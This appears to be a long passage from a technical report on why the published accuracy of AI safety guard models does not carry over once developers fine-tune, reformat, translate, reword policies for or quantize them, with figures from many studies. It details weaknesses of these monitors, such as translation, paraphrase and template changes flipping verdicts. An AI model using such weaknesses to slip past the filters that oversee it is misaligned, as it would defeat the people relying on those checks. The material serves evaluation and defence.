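*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closer to what developers do. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary chat prompts, all labelled. A second version was also trained on 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. Karne trained each version three times with different random seeds and set the threshold so that each guard flagged 1% of a large pool of ordinary prompts.

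| Measure | Untouched guard | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with harmless lookalikes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall, average of 24 unseen benchmarks | 44.2% | 46.1% | 33.4% |
| Recall, adversarial benchmarks only | 68.2% | 56.5% | 26.8% |
| False positive rate, ordinary chat prompts | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| False positive rate, XSTest | 0.4% | 13.7% | 9.6% |

If the developer of the first fine-tuned version had copied the untouched guard's results instead of testing, the reported average recall would have been almost right, and the false positive rate on ordinary prompts slightly too high. But the reported false positive rate on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, would have been too low by a factor of more than 30. Recall on adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a filter, also fell by nearly 12 points, a drop that doesn't show in the average.

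Karne traces the false positives to vocabulary. Only the harmful examples contained words such as "kill", so the guard learned to treat those words as evidence of harm, even in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Adding harmless lookalikes reduced these errors only modestly and lowered recall far more. The lookalikes approach dangerous subjects indirectly, as many attacks do, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe. According to Karne, the findings also hold for Llama Guard 3.

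Domain tuning can go much better. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the general model Qwen3-8B to detect breaches of Chinese financial regulations. On their own financial benchmark, the model's F1 score rose from 16.7 to 90.2 for user requests and from 22.9 to 85.4 for replies. Average F1 also rose on general benchmarks, which test for other dangers, from 79.2 to 81.0 across five for requests and from 79.6 to 82.4 across three for replies.

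The training data may explain part of the difference from Karne's result. For each request that broke a rule, Dou and colleagues generated a lawful one with similar wording. For example, they turned a question about how to fabricate financial statements into one about how to identify fabricated ones. The same vocabulary appeared under both labels, so the model could not classify requests by their words alone. But they did not test this feature separately, and they started from a general model, which had less specialized skill to lose. On the general benchmarks, the tuned model scored higher than Llama Guard 3 but lower than Qwen3Guard, which averaged about 87 for requests.

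*FinGuard* therefore shows that specialized training need not damage general safety, but it doesn't show that an existing guard would keep its general safety equally well. *YouthSafe* (2025) does start from an existing guard, Aegis-Guard Defensive, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama Guard, and trains it on about 9,500 snippets of conversation between young people and AI systems. The new guard is thus two rounds of training away from the model whose scores Meta published.

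On 2,921 held-out snippets, recall rose from 66% for Aegis-Guard to 89% for YouthSafe. Precision also rose, from 84% to 88%, so the higher recall didn't come simply from flagging more snippets indiscriminately. The result matters for a product like the homework-help chatbot because Llama Guard 3 caught only 8% of the risky snippets in the same test, even when the researchers gave it their own list of youth risks. A YouthSafe card that showed only Aegis-Guard's result would understate YouthSafe's performance on this task. However, the training and test snippets come from the same collection, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. A better score on youth risks also can't replace a fresh test on weapons or cybercrime.

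### Better as a classifier, mixed as a chatbot

OpenAI published results for both its guards and the general models behind them, so we can see how wrong an inherited score would have been. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and must label the text correctly under every one for its answer to count as correct. The larger guard scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller guard scored 43.6%, against 32.1% for gpt-oss-20b.

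If OpenAI had put the upstream results on the guards' cards, it would have understated their accuracy on its internal test by 11 to 14 percentage points. The gap was much smaller on public data. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, both guards had an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 80.4% and 78.7% for the models they came from. On ToxicChat, the larger guard gained 2.6 points and the smaller one 4.0. The guards improved most on the internal test, which is unsurprising because OpenAI trained them to apply supplied policies. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform them.

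OpenAI also tested how safely the guards behave as chatbots. It advises against using them that way, but anyone can download the weights and do so. It reused its worst-case misuse estimates from the gpt-oss models but ran new tests of everyday chat safety, including a set of difficult conversations that resemble real use. The table gives the share of replies that were not unsafe in four of the eleven categories.

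| Category | gpt-oss-120b | Guard made from it | gpt-oss-20b | Guard made from it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal data | 88.8% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Intent to self-harm | 95.0% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| Help with violent crime | 81.7% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 65.7% |

OpenAI describes the declines as minor and says the guards generally perform on par with the original models. That is fair for many categories, but the larger model's share of unsafe replies on self-harm intent rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. The smaller guard's score on one test of resistance to messages that try to hijack it fell from 63.9% to 51.2%.

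The same training therefore made the models better classifiers but, in some respects, less safe chatbots. Scores inherited from the upstream models would have been too low for classification and often too high for chat safety. Nobody could have worked out the size of either error from those scores alone.

### How much the results vary

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make ordinary chat models less safe, and the evidence for them is more extensive. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples. When they updated all the weights, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

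Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, seem to contradict this. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, and its average harmfulness barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale of 1 to 5. But they used LoRA, and Guo and colleagues also found no early damage with LoRA, so the training method explains most of the conflict. A card with only the description "fine-tuned on harmless data" could therefore refer to a model that has barely changed or one that has lost nearly all its refusals.

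Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation for the damage. In their models, the internal signal to refuse survived fine-tuning, but a stronger signal to answer overrode it near the output. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference for refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable inside a chat model after harmless fine-tuning, although the model had become more willing to comply.

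This account fits WildGuard better than the idea that training destroys the separation, since WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell from seven to one. That result also counts against the recommendation by Hossain and colleagues to use the Fisher score as a main indicator of a guard's health, because a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that WildGuard was fine.

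Even a developer who tests the outputs may get different results from one training run to the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. The seed affects details developers rarely think about, such as the order of the examples. Harmfulness rose in every combination of model and dataset, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, two runs with the same model, data and settings produced versions that fulfilled 73% and 82% of harmful requests.

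Fraser and colleagues studied chat models, so the spread for guards could be smaller or larger. But if a developer trains five versions of a guard with the same recipe, tests one and releases another, the published score is still an inherited result. The developer needs to test the version that users will download. Repeated runs show how much of an apparent improvement could be luck.

The guard used to measure safety can add its own error. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual chat model on 1,800 harmless examples, again with three seeds. Qwen3Guard, which they left unchanged, flagged 5.2% of the chat model's Korean replies to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read a sample of the replies without knowing which version had written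 them. Each found a real increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the guard measured. One of the researchers, reading under the same conditions, found no statistically clear increase.

The guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the chat model's Korean replies to harmless prompts. Nikkumbh and colleagues suggest that it was reacting partly to the style of the new replies. If so, a company that uses a guard to filter output can change the guard's false positive rate by fine-tuning only the chatbot whose replies it checks.

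## How input format, policy text and output parsing change verdicts

The homework company's wrapper doesn't change the guard's weights, but it can still shift the filter's recall and false positive rate from the 69% and 11% that Meta measured. If a student asks the chatbot why nitroglycerin is so unstable, an ordinary chemistry question about an explosive, the verdict depends on choices the wrapper's developer makes at every step, from the template to the final threshold.

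### Template and answer labels

The template's author decides how many earlier messages to include, how to label who wrote each one, how to phrase the instructions and which words the guard should answer with. Many guards come with a template that the loading software applies automatically. WildGuard doesn't, so the wrapper inserts the instructions itself and turns off the automatic formatting, according to Mozilla.ai's *WildGuard* documentation. A mistake here might mean the instructions are sent twice or not at all, and the guard could still produce an answer that looks normal.

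The template affects some guards more than others. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave five guards the same 1,445 prompts in seven templates. Six of the templates followed the formats of existing guards, and the seventh was minimal and generic.

| Guard | Accuracy with its own template | Lowest | Highest | Range (points) |
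|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

Qwen3Guard's and Granite Guardian's scores varied little between templates. That variation may be mostly chance, since Young's main test, which also used prompts suited to each guard, gave results up to 0.8 points away from the own-template results. ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard from Google, scored lowest with the generic template and highest with one from a different product. None of the five guards scored highest with its own template, so departing from the official format doesn't always lower a guard's score.

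Accuracy can be misleading here because 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 65%. ShieldGemma's best result may mean only that one template made it more likely to flag prompts. Young interprets the stable results as a sign that better guards recognize harm itself rather than the structure of the prompt, but five guards are too few to establish that. The loading software may also have added Qwen3Guard's standard instructions every time, which would have made the seven versions more alike than they seem.

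The labels a guard chooses between can also change its verdicts. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models to choose option A to flag a text or option B to leave it alone, then swapped the letters. On a benchmark of moral judgements, the swap lowered Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate from 26% to 4% and raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%. The swap had the opposite effect on OLMo-2-7B, raising its false positive rate from 3% to 73% and lowering its share of missed violations from 80% to 2%. Gemma apparently favoured the letter A, and OLMo the letter B.

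Hu ran this test on four models and three benchmarks. The swap reversed the main type of error in four of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, while rewording the instructions reversed it in only one. But rewording could also change error rates substantially without reversing the main type of error. For example, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%, but the model still flagged too much.

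The swap test included no guard models. Training on fixed answer words may protect guards from this problem, but a filter built on a general model lacks that protection. A guard that accepts any policy may also be more vulnerable, because the wrapper can set the answer words. For example, Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* wrapper adds an instruction to the developer's policy so that the model ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

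Larger changes of format can make a guard fail. *UniGuard* trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, presented as single messages, conversations and records of AI agents at work. The guard's F1 score rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, but hardly changed on ordinary prompts and replies. The original guard's good scores on ordinary messages were therefore a poor guide to its performance on the other formats.

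### Policy text

Mozilla.ai's wrappers for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma require the developer to write a policy, while its Llama Guard wrapper uses fixed categories. The documentation for the first two lists benchmark scores without the policy used to produce them. The ShieldGemma page, for instance, gives an F1 of 0.80 on WildGuardMix, a public set of prompts and replies. A developer who supplies a different policy can't tell from the page whether that score is relevant.

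Editing the policy changes the guard's task. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the guard flags 69 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 900 harmless ones. Suppose that 20 of the harmful prompts violate only the category on code interpreter abuse, and that the guard flags 15 of those. The homework company deletes this category because its chatbot can't run code, so 80 prompts now count as harmful and 920 as harmless. The guard catches 54 of the 80, so its recall is 67.5% instead of 69%. Its false positive rate is 10.8% if it follows the new policy, but 12.4% if it keeps flagging the 15 prompts that the company now allows.

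The developers could calculate the new recall because they knew how many errors belonged to each category. Those counts don't help when they add a category. If the company wants to block requests to write a graded essay, for example, Meta's test set has no items labelled for that purpose. Meta's 69% is correct for the categories Meta tested, but it doesn't measure how well the model catches these requests.

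A guard may also fail to follow an edit to its policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took examples that broke a supplied policy and removed only the broken rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard made for developer-written policies, switched in only 36%. It took some account of the policy, because it called nearly everything safe when the researchers removed all the rules. Some of the remaining rules may have covered the same examples, which would make "unsafe" a defensible verdict, but the general models faced the same difficulty.

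Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, while the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B barely changed. Their paper introduces a competing guard, so an outside replication would be useful.

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning doesn't change the task, so the upstream score at least measures the right thing, though it may be inaccurate. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used general models to judge records of AI agents' actions. They compared reworded policies, which three annotators had checked for equivalence, with deliberately more lenient policies. Moving the exceptions to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when an identical prompt was rerun. Switching from a strict policy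 to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".

In Weng and colleagues' results, every model reacted at least three times as strongly to the real change as to the rewording, as long as its output was readable. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model they tested, showed no effect of rewording beyond noise. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that the models react to both kinds of edit with "comparable strength".

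The wording matters more when the policy leaves room for interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them to judge six chatbots' replies to 400 problematic requests. It classed between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from copyright, where the measured rate moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in every other category. The judge here was also a general model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to guards, but a homework filter with a vague rule about "inappropriate help" could have a similar problem.

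### Language

The student might ask about nitroglycerin in Turkish while the template and policy remain in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this kind of mixture on 19 guards. Each guard had to decide whether to allow each of 1,220 recorded steps in which an AI agent was about to use a tool. The researchers translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the rest of the record unchanged. For comparison, they reworded the request in English in six ways. They measured noise with a version that differed only in its spacing.

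Translation changed more verdicts than rewording. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average share of changed verdicts exceeded the noise by 1.5 percentage points for French, 3.1 for Turkish and 4.4 for Amharic. English rewording never changed a general model's verdicts by more than 1.4 points beyond its noise. Guards built to monitor agents were the most sensitive. The verdicts of one of them, ShieldAgent, changed by 3.5 points with rewording and 7.7 with translation.

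The direction of the change varied. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 7.4 points, while the larger Nemotron 3.5's false positive rate rose by 5.0 points. ShieldAgent's false positive rate fell in all five languages. Some individual cases were much more extreme than the averages. When the researchers translated a request for a Paris hotel recommendation into Turkish, the guard TS-Guard blocked 92% of the request's steps, up from 12%.

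Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in recall or false positives in the three languages tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed none in any of the five. But Gemini also gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the request. It could evidently judge these steps from the rest of the record, so its stability is weak evidence of how well it reads Turkish, but a homework filter that checks a student's first question has no such record.

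The language a policy is written in can also affect a guard's scores. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study, had guards score chatbots' answers to asylum seekers' questions under the same policy in English and in Farsi. The guard Glider's two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of 180 answers. FlowJudge's differed that much for only three. According to the study, FlowJudge may simply be lenient, since it gave high scores to almost everything. Each of these guards ran only once, so part of Glider's variation could be noise.

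A developer could avoid the mixture by translating every message into English before the guard reads it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention this option but didn't test it, and translation rewords the message. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot replies and checked whether six guards changed their verdicts. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for less than 1% of the replies a guard had confidently scored as safe, and for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe, depending on the guard. The figures for unsafe replies may be too high, because one small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, and some paraphrases may have softened a reply enough to make it safe.

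### Length limits and generation

The template, the policy and the conversation must all fit within the guard's maximum input length. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system with a limit of 4,096 tokens, whose developers track how often it rejects an input for being too long. A wrapper could instead drop the oldest messages, cut off the end of the text or check the conversation in pieces. Dropping old messages may remove a chemistry lesson that explains a student's question. Cutting off the end may remove the question, along with any closing instructions on how the guard should format its verdict. If the wrapper splits the conversation, each piece may lack the context needed for a correct verdict.

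A long text can cause errors even if it fits in the guard's context window. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) varied the position of the harmful part within a longer prompt. The F1 scores of several guards dropped sharply when that part came early, although the paper's own guard stayed close to its best score at every position. Recall measured on short test prompts may therefore overstate recall on long conversations.

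The wrapper's author also sets the temperature and maximum length for the guard's answer. A length limit that suits Llama Guard's one-word verdict may be far too short for gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning first. If the output stops before the verdict, the wrapper has no verdict to read. A temperature of 0 removes deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because of numerical details in the serving software. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, the general model gpt-oss-120b, run at temperature 0, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing of the request differed.

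### Reading the answer

Even a simple text search can turn the generated text into the wrong decision. The word "unsafe" contains "safe", so a wrapper that passes any output containing "safe" would also pass every output that says "unsafe".

Outputs without any verdict are a harder problem, and some guards produce them often. In Young's template test, 13% to 21% of the outputs from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard were unreadable. Young also found that this guard and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes answered a prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. An automated search for long, conversational outputs flagged 13.6% of the Nemotron guard's responses and 11.1% of the IBM guard's.

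Mozilla.ai's wrappers handle a missing verdict in different ways:

| Wrapper | What it reads | If there is no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Whether the text contains "unsafe" | Passes the message |
| WildGuard | Yes-or-no answers about the request and, if supplied, the reply | Blocks the message and records the failure |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | VIOLATION or SAFE | Blocks the message and records the failure |
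| ShieldGemma | The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word | Calculates a score anyway |

The rule in Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation lets a message through even when the guard's output is empty. The WildGuard wrapper blocks the message when the output can't be read, so that no reply silently passes without a verdict. Passing unreadable cases lets some harmful messages through, but blocking them turns away students with harmless questions, so neither rule is right for every product. A wrapper could also retry or send the case to a person, though either would add a delay.

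Published rates depend on how the wrapper counts unreadable outputs. Suppose a guard has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% when its output is readable, and 2% of its outputs are unreadable regardless of content. If the wrapper counts these as safe, both rates shrink to 98% of their original values, or 67.6% and 10.8%. If it counts them as unsafe, each rate is two percentage points higher than that, at 69.6% and 12.8%.

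| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out of the calculation | 69.0% | 11.0% |
| Counted as safe | 0.98 × 69% = 67.6% | 0.98 × 11% = 10.8% |
| Counted as unsafe | 67.6% + 2% = 69.6% | 10.8% + 2% = 12.8% |

Even with differences this small, a filter that checks 100,000 harmless messages a day would block about 2,000 more of them under the stricter rule. If 15% of outputs were unreadable, which is within the range Young found for Nemotron, the stricter rule would raise recall from 59% to 74% and false positives from 9% to 24%. An evaluator who excludes unreadable outputs reports rates that no user will experience, since a working filter has to handle every message.

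In practice, unreadable outputs may also be more common for some kinds of prompts than for others. If 10% of outputs were unreadable for harmful prompts and none for harmless ones, recall would be 62% under the lenient rule and 72% under the strict one, with no change in false positives. How researchers count unreadable outputs can also affect their findings. Weng and colleagues report that rewording the policy changed 7.6% of Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts beyond noise if they ignore unreadable outputs, but 26.6% if they count each one as a change.

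ShieldGemma's wrapper avoids unreadable text by comparing two probabilities:

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

This formula always gives a score, even when neither answer was likely. If the model assigned 2% to "Yes", 1% to "No" and 97% to other words, the score would be 0.67 and the wrapper would block the message. The score doesn't show that the model was about to write something else, perhaps because the template was wrong. A developer can catch this by also recording the sum of the two probabilities, which is only 3% here.

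### Threshold and final decision

By default, the ShieldGemma wrapper blocks messages with a score of 0.5 or more. A new template or policy can raise or lower all the scores, which changes the balance of errors at that threshold. A new threshold might have recovered some of the accuracy that ShieldGemma lost in Young's test, but a developer would need labelled examples to choose one.

The wrapper may also have to combine several verdicts. Another ShieldGemma wrapper, published by the company Guardrails AI, supports only one policy at a time. A developer who wants to cover four kinds of harm could run four checks and block a message if any of them flags it. If each check had a false positive rate of 3% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5%. The errors would probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but the false positive rate for a single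 policy would still understate how often the filter blocks harmless messages.

When Mozilla.ai's WildGuard wrapper receives both a request and a reply, it marks the exchange as invalid if the model labels either one harmful. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the chatbot refuses. WildGuard can correctly label the request harmful and the reply harmless, and the wrapper will still return "invalid". A developer who uses that result to decide whether to show the reply would block the refusal. The Llama Guard wrapper has the model judge the reply in the context of the request, so a correct verdict would let the refusal through.

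After launch, developers can watch how often the filter blocks messages. *Persona Guardrail* points out that block rates don't measure errors unless somebody has labelled the messages independently. If the homework filter's block rate doubled after a template update, the developers would know something had changed, but they would have to read a sample of the messages to learn whether the filter was catching more dangerous requests or rejecting more questions about nitroglycerin.

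## How quantization and serving software change results

Running the guard differently could change the filter's verdicts even if the homework company kept the same template, policy and threshold. Llama Guard 4's 12 billion weights take up about 24 GB at 16 bits each. At 4 bits they would need little more than 6 GB and fit on a much cheaper graphics card. The company would probably download somebody else's compressed copy and load it with whatever serving software supports it.

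### Why rounding changes some verdicts

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values. The software takes a group of weights, finds the largest, and divides the range into as many steps as the bits allow. It stores each weight as a whole number of steps and stores the step size, called the scale, once for the group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, 4 bits give seven steps of 0.1 on either side of zero, so a weight of 0.234 becomes two steps, or 0.2. With 8 bits there are 127 smaller steps on either side, and the same weight becomes about 0.231.

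These errors pass through every layer and slightly shift the guard's final probabilities. A prompt that the original guard rates 99% likely to be unsafe will normally stay unsafe, while one rated 52% may not. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, estimate the chance that quantization reverses a decision:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

Here *m* is the margin, the distance from the original model's score to the decision boundary. σ is the standard deviation of the shifts that quantization causes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision exactly on the boundary flips half the time. The chance falls to 16% at one σ from the boundary and about 2% at two σ.

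Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so software can pick the best one. In 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of the reversed decisions had margins below two σ. The formula worked less well for chat models that chose between answers A and B, which is closer to how Llama Guard produces its verdict. One small model reversed 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%, because many fairly confident answers changed too.

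*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) provides better evidence for guards. It compares two of Cloudflare's decision models before and after compression. These models choose one answer from a fixed list, much as a guard chooses between safe and unsafe. The smaller model was less than 70% confident on about a sixth of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the format. Even the 4-bit format that changed the most answers changed only 11 of the 18,125 on which the uncompressed model was at least 90% confident.

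However, borderline cases matter to a filter. In the reward-model tests, compression changed up to 13% of a 1-billion-parameter model's decisions on deliberately tricky comparisons, but only a few percent on easy chat. Prompts written to slip past a guard may also lie close to its decision boundary, and if so, compression would affect them more than ordinary messages.

### Llama Guard 4 at 8 and 4 bits

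Red Hat AI ran its 8-bit Llama Guard 4 and the original on the same 39 datasets with the same software. With 8-bit quantization, average F1 fell from 0.671 to 0.669 and average recall from 0.571 to 0.568. Red Hat AI's 4-bit version had an average F1 of 0.665. The table gives average recall and the recall on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all 39 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.563 |
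| I-Physical-Safety | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| I-Controversial | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.370 |
| I-CoNa | 0.719 | 0.708 | 0.685 |
| HateCheck | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.649 |
| DICES 350 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The 8-bit version's largest fall is on I-Physical-Safety, but it may involve very few prompts. All three recalls are whole hundredths, which suggests about 100 harmful items, so the 8-bit guard probably caught 31 instead of 34. The 4-bit guard rounds its weights more coarsely and still caught 33. This is too little evidence to conclude that compression weakens the guard on physical dangers. The rise on I-Controversial is even less reliable, because 0.425 and 0.450 would fit 17 and 18 prompts out of 40.

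The 4-bit guard's losses on hateful content look more systematic. Its recall fell by 4.9 points on stereotypes and by 1.5 to 3.4 points on each of five hate-related datasets (I-CoNa, DynaHate, HateCheck, Hatemoji Check and ToxiGen), compared with 0.8 points on average. Recall rose slightly on ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to chatbots. Patterns are easy to find in 39 results after the fact, so this one needs to be tested on new data. A school that mainly wants to stop racist abuse has good reason to ask for that test.

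Red Hat AI summarizes its comparisons as "recovery", the compressed guard's score as a percentage of the original's. Average F1 recovery was 99.4% at 8 bits and 99.1% at 4 bits. This average gives a dataset of a few dozen prompts the same weight as one with thousands, and gains on some datasets offset losses on others. Recall fell on 22 datasets at 8 bits and on 28 at 4 bits. A guard can also have high recovery and still perform poorly. On DICES 350, both compressed versions had 100% recovery but missed about 94% of the harmful items, as the original did.

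The results also don't show much about false positives. In more than half of the datasets, F1 equals the value calculated from the recall assuming no false positives, so those datasets probably contain only harmful items. The homework company couldn't tell from the averages whether a compressed guard would block more questions about nitroglycerin.

### Similar scores, different verdicts

F1 can also stay stable while the balance of errors changes. Meta compared its 8-bit Llama Guard 3 with the original on six kinds of input. For replies in conversations that involved tools, F1 rose slightly, from 0.825 to 0.827, while recall fell from 88.4% to 86.5% and the false positive rate fell from 17.6% to 15.5%. The 8-bit version missed more unsafe replies but wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the F1 score.

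Recall fell in all six of Meta's comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.0 points. Meta describes the effect as very small, which is reasonable for most uses. Still, the largest drop, on multilingual replies, raised the share of harmful replies missed from 19.5% to 21.5%, an increase of about a tenth. Raising the threshold slightly would have a similar effect, so a developer might be able to recover the lost recall by lowering it, though this would produce more false positives.

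Two guards with identical recall and false positive rates can still disagree about individual messages. If a compressed guard misses five harmful prompts that the original caught but catches five that the original missed, recall stays the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland found almost the same pattern with the larger of their two decision models. A 4-bit version changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another, so the number of correct answers fell by only six.

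*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), an early study of such reversals, explains why they tend to balance. Models usually have larger margins when they are right, so a correct answer is less likely to change than an incorrect one. But there are more correct answers to begin with, so a model can lose about as many as it gains. However, with one 4-bit method, the smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested got 265 decisions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 101 right that it had previously got wrong.

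For a model card, the upstream recall may therefore be a fair estimate of how many harmful messages a compressed guard catches, but a poor guide to which ones. If the original had blocked all 50 worrying prompts the school tried, someone would still have to try them on the compressed copy. Red Hat AI and Meta published only totals, which don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. Counting those changes requires a paired test, which compares the two guards' verdicts item by item.

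### Older guards and retraining

*Quantized version of meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b* compared a 4-bit copy of the original Llama Guard with the full model on about 5,000 ToxicChat messages. Average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, fell about 5%, from 0.3625 to 0.3450. The comparison has no breakdown by type of harm.

The unquantized model's score of 0.3625 is more surprising, because Inan and colleagues had reported 0.626 for Llama Guard on ToxicChat using a closely related metric, the area under the precision-recall curve. That gap is about 15 times as large as the loss from quantization. The two tests may have used different labels or revisions of the dataset, or the developer may have scored the guard's yes-or-no verdicts instead of its probabilities. If the card had compared the quantized model's 0.3450 with Meta's 0.626 instead, readers would have blamed quantization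 for a difference that came almost entirely from the test.

In 2024, Meta pruned, retrained and quantized its 1-billion-parameter guard to make Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which is small enough to run on a phone. The new model is about 440 MB, a seventh of the original size. When Meta tested it, F1 and the false positive rate were both better than the original's in English and in five of eight other languages. The remaining three languages did not improve on both measures. This is a good result for such a small model, but retraining could have improved or worsened performance. The original guard's scores would have been wrong for the new one.

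### How much the software contributes

A compressed model often runs on different serving software from the original. The software alone can change some verdicts, because doing the same calculation in a different order gives slightly different rounding errors. Blagojevich and Sunderland separated the effects of compression and software by giving their two models the same 2,400 questions under different conditions.

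| What changed | Answers changed, smaller model | Answers changed, larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Server restarted, same file and settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Serving software, weights still at 16 bits | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Weights reduced to 8 bits, same software | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits, same software | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

Restarting llama.cpp changed no answers. With vLLM, restarting a 4-bit version changed about 20 of 2,400 answers, almost as many as switching to one of the 8-bit formats did. So if an 8-bit guard disagrees with the original on 1% of messages, some of that disagreement may not come from the weights. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend running both versions on the same software and restarting the compressed version at least twice to see how often its answers change.

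These figures come from two related models on one type of machine, so they may differ for other models or hardware. They suggest that a hosted copy with weights still at 16 bits, such as one that runs in vLLM instead of Meta's example software, would give nearly the same verdicts as the original, provided the software loads the model correctly.

### The fault in vLLM

In February 2026, vLLM's developers fixed a bug that had severely degraded quantized Llama 4 models. When vLLM loaded such a model, it reordered some of the weights but not their scales, so those weights could be multiplied by the wrong scale. For example, a stored value of 3 with a scale of 0.1 should represent 0.3, but with another group's scale of 0.02 it would become 0.06.

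A quantized Llama 4 Scout scored 5.38% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because of a fault in the software that loaded it. After the fault was fixed, it scored 91.13%, slightly more than the unquantized model's 90.67%. The quantized file was sound, although developers had blamed the loss on quantization itself.

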